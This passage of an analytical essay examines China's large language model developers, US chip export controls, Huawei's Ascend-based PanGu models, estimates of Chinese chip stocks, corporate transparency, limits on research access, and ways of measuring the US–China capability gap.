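MiniMax chose to raise money on the stock market. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, reported that it sought a valuation of up to $6.5 billion and would spend about 90 per cent of the money raised on research and development. It lost $1.87 billion in 2025 on revenue of $79 million. About $1.36 billion of that loss arose in the last three months of the year, when the company spent only about $70 million on research, and most of this quarterly loss almost certainly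 came from another rise in the value of the investors' shares before the listing. A lawsuit was a more direct threat to the company. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over its video generator in September 2025, and the listing document's chapter on risks puts the worst case at $75 million in damages, nearly a year's revenue.

Moonshot avoided openness in 2023 but later moved towards it. In July 2025 it published the weights of Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, and in 2026 it was still among the leading developers of open models.

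DeepSeek rose the fastest of the start-ups. It released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. MERICS describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1, particularly in reasoning. Nvidia's shares then fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day. DeepSeek kept to its plan of publishing its models, and V4 models were available by August 2026.

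## Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and the supply of chips

DeepSeek got an early start because High-Flyer had bought chips before October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. Companies that began later could use older stock, weaker versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, or Chinese chips. Huawei designed the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, ran one of the largest machines built from Ascend chips.

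### The export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip came under the rule if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handled, was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

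Nvidia's A100 only just met both export-control thresholds. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because the controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without reducing computing speed. It did this with the A800 in late 2022 and the H800, a version of the newer H100, in 2023.

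| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Speed × bits | Links (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

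On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the condition about the speed of links between chips, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It also added a limit based on computing speed relative to chip area, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than half the computing speed of an A100 but faster links.

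For most of 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy H800 chips, which did the arithmetic used in training as fast as the H100. The controls made large training runs less efficient but did not prevent them.

### Why slower links matter

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many. Chips that share a layer have to swap partial results several times before moving on to the next layer. Groups of chips that work on different text must also combine their corrections to the parameters at every training step, and any chip that is waiting for data sits idle.

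Suppose that on H100s a training step takes 10 seconds of calculation and 3 seconds of communication over these links. On H800s the communication would take

3 × (900 ÷ 400) = 6.75 seconds

If the chips calculate first and communicate afterwards, the step grows from 13 to 16.75 seconds, or 29 per cent. If they do both at once, the step takes about 10 seconds on either chip, because the communication finishes while the chips are still calculating. This is why ByteDance and High-Flyer put so much work into software that overlaps the two. The damage was also limited because only the links between chips in the same server were slower. Traffic between servers uses separate network equipment.

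According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 per cent, to manage communication. They might have needed some of those units on an H100 too, so that share is an upper limit on the processing capacity they lost in this way to the H800's slower links.

### Counting China's chips in 2023

Only Nvidia and its customers knew how many of these chips Chinese companies held. Outsiders relied on leaks to journalists, market research, executives' remarks and technical papers, and these sources' figures measured different things.

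LatePost, a Chinese business publication, reported in June 2023 that ByteDance had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia chips that year, worth more than $1 billion. In August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had together ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery in 2023 and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. Later in the year the research firm Omdia estimated how many H100s Nvidia had shipped to each large customer. The Chinese customers on its list presumably received H800s.

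| Source | What it counted | ByteDance | The four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatePost | A100s and H800s ordered in 2023, delivered or not | About 100,000 | – |
| Financial Times | A800s ordered for delivery in 2023 | – | About 100,000 |
| Omdia | H100-class chips shipped in 2023 | 20,000 | 125,000 |
| ByteDance's MegaScale paper | A100-generation chips in its largest language-model cluster, September 2023 | More than 10,000 | – |

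The figures for ByteDance differ by a factor of ten but may be consistent, since a company can order 100,000 chips, receive some by December and use only part of those to train language models. The totals for the four companies are harder to combine. If the Financial Times and Omdia were counting different chips, the four bought about 225,000 in 2023. If the newspaper's sources used "A800" loosely for all of Nvidia's China versions, the total could be little more than half that.

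Prices provide a partial check on these reports. The Financial Times' figures for 2023 work out at $10,000 per chip, a reasonable price for an A800 but much too low for an H800. LatePost's 100,000 chips included H800s, so they should have cost well over $1 billion. The $4 billion for 2024 is even harder to convert into a number of chips, because it would buy 400,000 at $10,000 each or about 130,000 at $30,000. Many of these chips may never have arrived, because the October 2023 rule came into force before Nvidia could deliver them.

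Companies described their chip stocks without giving numbers. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, enough for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan. Baidu said its reserve would let it keep improving ERNIE Bot for the next year or two. Both companies had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but being proved wrong within months would have embarrassed them.

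Technical papers are the most reliable of these sources, but they show only the minimum number of chips a developer had. Tsinghua's paper shows that Zhipu had 768 A100s for GLM-130B, and the InternLM report describes a run on 1,024 chips, but neither lists the developer's other chips. All of these sources could also miss chips that a company rented abroad or bought through dealers. Reuters found vendors in Shenzhen selling A100s for about $20,000 each, twice the normal price, though only in small numbers.

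Even the low total was large by the standards of published Chinese models. If 100,000 A800s ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would deliver

100,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about 300 times GPT-3's training compute. No company could have used all of this for one model, because four companies shared the chips and also needed them to run chatbots, recommend videos and serve cloud customers. Still, the estimates make it unlikely that the leading internet companies were too short of chips in 2023 to train a model much larger than those they described.

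### Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory

Chinese developers relied mainly on Nvidia chips to build models before the export controls. Only three of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao studied are known to have run entirely on Chinese hardware, among them Huawei's PanGu-α.

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 with a rated speed of 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four-fifths of the A100's. *PanGu-α Introduction* advertises a "domestic full-stack" of hardware and software, from the chip to the MindSpore programming framework. The design was domestic, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the original chip, and American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. Huawei then had to rely on its stock until Chinese factories could make a replacement.

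Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in March 2018 under a plan to develop Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau as a single technology region. According to Ding and Xiao, it followed a series of talks in which Xi Jinping stressed the importance of technology to Guangdong. The laboratory works with universities in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. Its main contribution to large models was computing power. Its Cloud Brain II machine had 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, more than five times as many chips as Zhipu provided for GLM-130B. The machine supported Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and PanGu-α.

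By 2023 Huawei had an improved chip, the Ascend 910B. That November, Reuters reported that Baidu had ordered 1,600 of them as an alternative to Nvidia's A100. The order was a sign that a leading model developer would consider switching, but it amounted to less than 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips that the four internet companies had reportedly ordered for the year.

### How much training did PanGu-α get?

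*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes models with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. The team gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw Chinese text and cut it to 1.1 terabytes, about 250 billion tokens, partly by discarding web pages that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words.

The largest model ran on 2,048 Ascend 910s. Partway through, the team moved half of them to other experiments. The losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text, were still falling when training ended, and Zeng and colleagues called their models "under-trained". The 40 billion tokens that Ding and Xiao report for the largest come to

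(4 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (2.07 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.19

tokens per parameter, or one token for every five parameters. GPT-3 had about nine times as many. By the standard of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, PanGu-α would have needed about 4.1 trillion, a hundred times what it got.

The 40 billion does not appear in the text of the PanGu-α paper, and the paper's training settings point to a very different number. They list 130,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each, then another 130,000 with 1,024. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so the total is

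130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 4.09 × 10¹¹

or 409 billion tokens. The difference changes the whole assessment of the model:

| | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (GPT-3 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, according to Ding and Xiao | 40 billion | 0.19 | 16% |
| PanGu-α, from its listed settings | 409 billion | 2.0 | 161% |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.7 | 100% |

The two totals differ by almost exactly a factor of ten, so the step counts in the paper may have one zero too many. The figure of 40 billion probably came from the paper's chart of loss against the number of tokens.

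A rival's calculation supports the lower total. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), the paper on Inspur's large model, puts PanGu-α at 796.3 petaFLOP/s-days. The usual formula gives about 575 for 40 billion tokens. But developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which raises the number of operations per parameter and token from 6 to about 8. This would bring the estimate for PanGu-α to about 770, close to Inspur's figure. It would also mean that Yuan 1.0's own 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days included repeated work. On the usual formula, that figure would fall to about 3,070, below GPT-3's 3,640, so Yuan 1.0 may not have matched GPT-3's training compute.

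The more likely total for PanGu-α is therefore 40 billion tokens. The transfer of 1,024 chips to other work fits Ding and Xiao's view that the team was short of computing power. If they are right, the 2022 controls did not cause the shortage, since they came a year and a half later.

Zeng and colleagues published little evidence of what the largest model could do. They ran their main tests, which covered reading, reasoning and classification, only on the two smaller models. For the largest, they reported better predictions of unseen web text and showed samples of poems, summaries, dialogue and fiction. They judged roughly 90 per cent of the samples in its best categories acceptable, but did not describe how they judged them.

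### PanGu-Σ: a trillion parameters on 512 chips

Huawei's next large model came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *PanGu-Σ* that the model had 1.085 trillion parameters and was trained on 329 billion tokens. Training took about 100 days on 512 Ascend 910 chips, a quarter of the number PanGu-α started with.

They built the model from the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α, not from the 207-billion one. They kept its lower 32 layers as ordinary layers that process every token. In the upper eight, they replaced the main block of parameters with 640 experts, each of which began as a copy of the original block. The experts account for almost the whole model:

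8 × 640 × 2 × 5,120 × 20,480 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹²

Ren and colleagues replaced the usual routing component with a fixed table:

1. The software labels each piece of text with one of 40 domains, such as Chinese, English, code or law. Every domain has its own group of experts.
2. Within the group, the table sends the token to one expert. The team filled in the table at random before training and never changed it.

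This saves computation, since there is no routing component to train, and it keeps tokens from being concentrated in a few experts. It also lets a customer extract the part for one domain and run it alone. The part for Chinese dialogue had about 38 billion parameters. However, the table assigns experts based only on the token itself. The English word "bank" would go to the same expert in a given layer whether the sentence was about a river or a loan, although the shared layers below would already have incorporated some of the context.

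Since each token used one expert per layer, only about 13 billion parameters were active at a time. The training compute was therefore about

6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (3.29 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

or 8 per cent of GPT-3's. PanGu-Σ had five times as many parameters as PanGu-α but took only about half the compute, even if PanGu-α did stop at 40 billion tokens.

Most of the trillion parameters were also trained on little text. Four domains (Chinese, English, a mixture of the two, and code) supplied about 304 billion of the 329 billion tokens, and the other 36 supplied about 25 billion. If all the groups of experts were the same size, as the size of the dialogue model suggests, 90 per cent of the experts were trained on less than 8 per cent of the tokens.

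Memory was the main engineering problem. Ren and colleagues estimated that training a trillion-parameter model normally would take more than 32 terabytes of memory, which would require more than 1,000 chips. They moved much of this data to the servers' CPU memory, but moving parameters back and forth made training unacceptably slow. They then changed the software to move and update only the experts that the current text was using. This made training 6.3 times as fast, at 69,905 tokens per second. Without this change, training on 329 billion tokens would have taken almost a year.

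The chips were still idle most of the time. At that speed, each one did about 11 trillion useful operations per second, or 4 per cent of its rated maximum. The chips used to train InternLM probably reached about 41 per cent of theirs. PanGu-Σ is an impressive example of training a huge model on fewer chips than it would normally need, but it is weak evidence that Ascends could compete with Nvidia's chips in ordinary training.

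On 16 Chinese tests, without examples or extra training, PanGu-Σ scored 64.6 on average, against 60.7 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and 48.6 for the small PanGu-α. It beat Titan on 11 tests, but four fill-in-the-blank tests accounted for 93 per cent of its lead, and its advantage on the other 12 averaged only a third of a point. Titan was also 15 months old when PanGu-Σ was released, and the results table omits GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

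### BaGuaLu and the 174 trillion parameters

The largest parameter count in Ding and Xiao's survey is for BaGuaLu, a 2022 project by Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab. It ran on the New Generation Sunway, a supercomputer built from Chinese-designed processors. Ding and Xiao's table lists a model of 14.5 trillion parameters and a system "able to train up to 174T", but elsewhere they write that the team trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain scale AI model* also gives the 174 trillion figure and compares it to the number of synapses in a human brain.

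*BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022), the project's own paper, supports the table. It reports that the system trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, using over 37 million processor cores. It claims only that the system is able to train models with 174 trillion parameters, not that it has done so.

That capability depends mainly on memory and software. At the 16 bytes per parameter that Ren and colleagues assumed, a model with 174 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 petabytes. Engineers need to run only a few training steps to show that a machine can hold such a model and complete a step at a good speed. A fully trained model needs hundreds of thousands of steps, enough text to make use of its parameters, and tests of what it has learned. If it had been trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, the larger BaGuaLu would have had 580 parameters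 for every token. Ding and Xiao's table lists neither its total training compute nor a test score.

The machine was still remarkably fast. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, it could have performed all the computation used to train GPT-3 in under four days. Ding and Xiao point out that its processors were made with a rather dated 14-nanometre process, so Chinese engineers had made up for weaker chips by using a great many of them. However, a national supercomputer has many other users, and a demonstration does not show that a laboratory could use it for the months needed to develop a model.

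### Did chips hold Chinese laboratories back?

Export controls did not keep Chinese laboratories from building strong models in 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took roughly ten times GPT-3's compute. The chip-hours exclude earlier experiments, but the run shows that a skilled team could train a strong model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

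Huawei also showed that a full-scale run on Chinese chips was possible. In April 2025 it described Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. The compute was about

6 × (1.35 × 10¹¹) × (1.32 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is 34 times GPT-3's and, if PanGu-α stopped at 40 billion tokens, more than 200 times PanGu-α's. Another Huawei model, with 72 billion parameters of which 16 billion are active, arranges its experts in groups so that every Ascend has the same amount of work.

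Huawei knows its Ascend chips better than its customers do. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascends, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it fits the view in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the American research group Epoch AI, that Chinese laboratories can train on weaker domestic chips at a higher cost. Epoch AI also found that Chinese chips had narrowed the gap in rated speed, which was about tenfold in 2018. As PanGu-Σ showed, however, a chip's rated speed can be a poor guide to its performance in training.

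DeepSeek's statements are the best evidence that chips limited it. Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading proprietary models because it had received less training compute. V3.2 was otherwise a success, and DeepSeek had little to gain from volunteering this weakness, though developers have some reason to blame weak results on their equipment.

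It is harder to tell whether chips or money limited computing at the start-ups that depended on investors. Zhipu and MiniMax lost far more than they earned, and would have had to ration computing even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any chip. Zhipu's price rise in 2026 points more clearly to a shortage of supply, because the company had customers willing to pay and still lacked capacity. Domestic production had grown by then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips, though the study's title still refers to "China's compute gap".

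The controls therefore seem to have had their main effect after 2023. In 2023, the leading companies still had old stock and could legally buy A800s and H800s until October, and the models they described used much less computing power than they had apparently bought. The shortage worsened as the largest training runs grew and as millions of people began using the finished models, which left fewer chips for training new ones.

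## What stayed out of public view

Companies did not publish how many AI chips they had, so outsiders had to estimate China's stock from leaks and market research. Trade secrecy explains that gap, but other gaps had different causes. Chinese institutions cut foreigners off from some records, much public information was hard to use without good Chinese, and some military research was presumably classified. Because the causes differ, a missing parameter count, for instance, is very weak evidence that a company works for the army.

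### Commercial secrecy

Chinese developers often described their large models in detail before ChatGPT and disclosed less afterwards. Baidu, for example, published a paper on ERNIE 3.0 Titan but did not disclose even the size of ERNIE 4.0, and Zhipu said much less about its 2023 models than about GLM-130B. Exceptions included Huawei's detailed account of PanGu-Σ in March 2023.

American companies were also disclosing less. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the make-up of its training data in 2020, but left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4. A Chinese company that withheld such figures in 2023 was therefore acting much like OpenAI, its main American competitor.

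Researchers at Stanford and other American universities measure how open AI companies are with 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses. Their first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered ten companies, none of them Chinese, so Baidu and Alibaba have no scores from that time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the first to include Chinese companies. The researchers scored Alibaba and DeepSeek from public documents because neither company submitted a report. Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Zhipu did not reply. The index covers only companies, so it excludes BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

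Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41. IBM scored 95 and OpenAI 35. The companies also differed widely in what they disclosed, which the totals don't show. The table gives the percentage of available points they earned on selected subjects in the index.

| Subject | Alibaba (Qwen 3) | DeepSeek (R1) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
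|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and design of the model | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing used in development | 11 | 44 | 0 | 11 |
| Risks | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Measures to reduce risks | 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Amount and kinds of use | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Customers, products and benefits | 0 | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |

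DeepSeek earned its computing points by disclosing the training time, the hardware, who supplied it and how the company divided it among teams. Alibaba disclosed only that it supplied its own hardware. Neither company stated its total training compute, but outsiders could estimate it with the usual formula because both published their models' parameter counts and the amount of training data. OpenAI and Google disclosed neither figure for the models in the table.

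In 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba were more open about the size of their models than two of their strongest American competitors. They disclosed much less about the risks of their models and almost nothing about what happened after release. Their results matched on 88 of the 100 questions. Of the other 12, DeepSeek alone met the criterion on nine and Alibaba alone on three.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have understated Chinese openness. A Chinese speaker ran extra searches, but some questions may assume Western-style oversight, whereas China's 2023 chatbot rules rely on inspections by officials.

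The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had rewritten the questions and only nine stayed the same, so the drop does not show that companies became less open by that amount. Some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage. After October 2022, Chinese developers may also have kept quiet about their hardware because naming their chips could draw the attention of American export officials.

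### The limits on CNKI

CNKI, the academic portal that CSET searched, holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of the scholarly work published in China. On 1 April 2023 it suspended foreign access to several databases. *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reports that these included theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census, and that the suspension was apparently a response to a directive from the security services.

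Libraries heard a more bureaucratic explanation. According to HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023), the vendor said that CNKI had to comply with rules on sending data abroad that took effect in September 2022. The California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* refers to a legal audit. Both explanations could be true, since the security services might have asked CNKI to apply the new rules strictly.

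The effects varied by subscriber. Hong Kong Baptist University expected to keep access to theses, while the University of Hong Kong lost it for three months. HKU Libraries' *Important Notice* shows that theses and conference papers returned there in July 2023 and the census and economic statistics in April 2024, but patents remained suspended. East View, which distributes CNKI abroad, published a *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) that also lists patents as unavailable after the other databases had returned.

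The suspension probably did little to hide China's large language models. CNKI's main journal database stayed open, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing*, and the developers of the best-known models usually published in English on open websites. Scholars worried more that the limits would spread to the journals. Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku told Times Higher Education that CNKI was perhaps the main place to find good work from obscure provincial institutions. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they might have missed "some transformative development happening in a provincial lab".

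CSET lacked full theses for its 2023 study because Georgetown University's library did not subscribe to them, not because of the April restrictions. Judging by the titles, CSET thought theses might contain a higher share of relevant work than the journals did, so the lack of a subscription may have limited its research more than the restrictions did.

CSET also warned that limits on access to research could lead rival countries to imagine the worst. Its example was the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist.

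### The missing supercomputers

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Operators run a standard calculation called Linpack and submit the result. China's Sunway TaihuLight led the list from 2016 to 2018, but around 2021 China stopped submitting its fastest machines. Tom's Hardware links the change to the US adding Sunway's centre in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon to its Entity List. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said Chinese researchers had told him they were not permitted to submit.

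By 2022 China had completed prototypes of three exascale computers, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second, but they did not appear on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* names them as the New Generation Sunway, also called OceanLight, the Tianhe-3 and a machine from Sugon. The Chinese press was fairly open about the motive for keeping them off the list. A Global Times commentary, quoted in South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, warned that companies that ranked well might face American sanctions.

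Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* reports that China's domestic ranking for 2023, like the American-led Top500, left out the exascale machines. The total number of Chinese systems on the Top500 fell from 134 in June 2023 to 63 in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. Despite this decline in listed systems, Dongarra believed at the time that the United States was probably behind China in exascale computing.

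The operators withheld official measurements of the unlisted machines but did not keep their existence secret, and scientists still published work done on them. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 appeared in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing research, and the BaGuaLu paper described training AI models on the New Generation Sunway.

In June 2026, LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the Top500, ending a period without new Chinese leaders on the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its measured speed as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That result is a poor guide to AI capacity, because the list's Linpack test uses more precise arithmetic than AI training needs. LineShine has no graphics chips, and it came only fourth in a related test that allows less precise arithmetic. The Top500 is also unsuited to counting the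 clusters that companies such as ByteDance used for language models, and the operators did not have to submit them.

### Names in two alphabets

Some gaps were not due to secrecy. For example, CSET could not establish the Chinese names of 30 per cent of first authors.

The trouble comes from pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet. A Chinese name usually has two or three characters, each pronounced as one syllable. CSET counts about 7,000 characters in common use but only 1,280 syllables, even when the same sound in a different tone counts as a new syllable. Journals normally leave out the tone marks, which reduces the number to roughly 430. Many then shorten the given name to initials. For a given name of two characters, the number of possible forms falls at each step:

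| How the journal prints the given name | Possible forms |
|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 7,000 × 7,000 = 49 million |
| Pinyin without tones | 430 × 430 ≈ 185,000 |
| Initials (23 letters can begin a syllable) | 23 × 23 = 529 |

Parents use far fewer characters, so the real numbers are smaller, but the loss is still severe. Surnames help little because most people share one of about 200. Wu Fei (吴飞), an AI professor at Zhejiang University, and Wu Feng (吴枫), who directs a brain-inspired AI laboratory in Hefei, both become "Wu, F.". Their employers' names can distinguish them, but people change jobs and often hold more than one at a time.

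Such errors can distort a survey in either direction. If researchers fail to connect a person's Chinese and English papers, they count one author as two and make the field look broader than it is. If they merge two people with the same romanised name, they may mistake them for one prolific scientist or wrongly list a civilian as having a military employer. CSET's total of 1,760 authors could contain both kinds of error.

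Some public information was also overlooked abroad because it was in Chinese. Liang Wenfeng explained DeepSeek's plans to a Chinese business publication in May 2023, but few foreign analysts noticed. In an interview with Kuo in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, William Hannas of CSET, speaking about science in general, called classified collection the least productive way to follow foreign research, because the best material is "hiding in plain sight".

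### Military links

Open sources show several connections between Chinese AI research and the armed forces. Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection, held senior posts at both the CAS Institute of Automation and the National University of Defense Technology, which the defence and education ministries run together. Hannas and colleagues report that Beijing's city government set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in the city in 2018 as a framework for cooperation between local universities, the army's Academy of Military Science and others. The institute studies medicine and brain imaging as well as brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

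These shared affiliations give the army a way to learn about civilian research and influence it, but they do not show that it ordered any particular project. American defence agencies paid for much of Zhu Songchun's work in California, but that did not make his computer vision research a weapons programme.

A contract is stronger evidence because it names a buyer and what the supplier must deliver. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Their uses included intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and predicting when equipment would need repair. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that private companies and universities won contracts,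 as did state-owned arms makers.

Such records show that the Chinese military was buying AI for many specific tasks and that civilian organisations supplied some of it. They cannot show how much it bought under classified contracts. A supplier may sell the military an ordinary product, such as a translation system, that it also sells to other customers.

To show that a laboratory was part of a weapons programme, an outsider would need evidence of a particular system, a military organisation responsible for it, and continued funding or tests. The published reasons for putting BAAI and Zhipu on the Entity List do not meet that standard.

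CSET set aside most of the papers it found on military applications because it considered the technology old. Published military papers therefore seem to have contained little relevant to general AI, although an army with a breakthrough would have good reason not to publish it.

### Was there a secret AGI project?

Open sources cannot rule out that China was running a large AGI project in secret, though none of the three English-language surveys reported one. Whether outsiders would have noticed such a project depends mainly on its size.

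An undisclosed cluster of 100,000 A100s would have about as many chips as the four large internet companies together had reportedly ordered for delivery in 2023, enough to train a model with some 300 times GPT-3's compute in 90 days. At 0.4 kilowatts each, the chips alone would draw about 40 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. Such a purchase would probably have shown up in Nvidia's sales, dealers' prices or the market research that tracked large customers. The electricity use would reveal less, and satellite pictures can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing.

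A project a tenth of that size, needing about 10,000 A100s and perhaps 8 megawatts, would have been much easier to miss. High-Flyer's cluster was that size, and the foreign surveys overlooked it. A government laboratory could also have avoided Nvidia chips. At the speed reported for BaGuaLu, the New Generation Sunway could have done about 25 times GPT-3's training compute in 90 days. No published evidence shows that anyone used it this way.

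MiniMax began with just over ten researchers, so a secret laboratory might need only a few dozen good ones, but they would be harder to hide than that number suggests. In 2023 few people in China had trained a very large model, and many of them had published papers. If a secret project had recruited a group of them, they would probably have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb.

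No similar silence has come to light in Chinese AI. Zhu Songchun, Zeng Yi and Tang Jie all continued to work in public, and the Chinese models that later surprised foreigners, above all DeepSeek's, came from companies that had announced what they were doing. However, the surveys did not include a systematic check for researchers who had disappeared from the literature, and the problem with romanised names would have made one difficult.

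How much this absence of evidence counts for can be put roughly in numbers. Let p be the probability that someone gives to a secret project before looking for traces, and d the chance that outsiders would have detected it if it existed. If they find nothing, and assuming that they would not have raised a false alarm, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the starting probability that a hidden project exists is 10 per cent. If the project used 100,000 chips, the chance of detecting it, d, might be 0.8, and finding nothing would reduce the probability to about 2 per cent. For a small project, d might be only 0.2, and the probability would still be about 8 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but finding nothing lowers the probability more for the large project as long as it is easier to detect.

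The public evidence is strong evidence against a secret Chinese project in 2023 that was larger than anything the leading companies were doing. It is weak evidence against a smaller classified programme, and almost no evidence against the secret use of existing models. A few dozen military engineers could have downloaded Qwen-14B and adapted it on a closed network without buying many chips, recruiting a famous scientist or publishing anything.

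## How outsiders estimated the capability gap

Outsiders disagreed about how far behind China was, in part because of secrecy. They also disagreed about models that anyone could test, partly because they measured different things.

### Scores, computing power and time

Analysts usually describe the gap in one of three ways. Some compare two models' scores on the same test. Others compare training compute, which is a better measure of a laboratory's resources than of what its model can do. The third method is to measure the time lag between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that performs as well.

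Estimates of the gap can differ widely for a single pair of models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the InternLM report followed in June. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's undisclosed training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Measure | Gap between InternLM and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 6 points |
| MMLU (questions from US exams) | 19 points |
| Training compute | GPT-4 had about 21 times as much |
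| Time since the release of an American model that InternLM equalled on MMLU | About 6 months, counting from ChatGPT |

Each doubling of compute usually brings only a modest improvement, so GPT-4's 21-fold advantage in compute does not make it 21 times as capable. The six-month lag is how long ago OpenAI had released a model as good as InternLM, not how long a Chinese laboratory would need to match GPT-4. In June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release, Alibaba's largest Qwen2 model still scored about two points lower on MMLU.

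Release dates can also understate a lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. A rival that released its models as soon as they were trained would look closer to OpenAI than it was.

### C-Eval and its leaderboard

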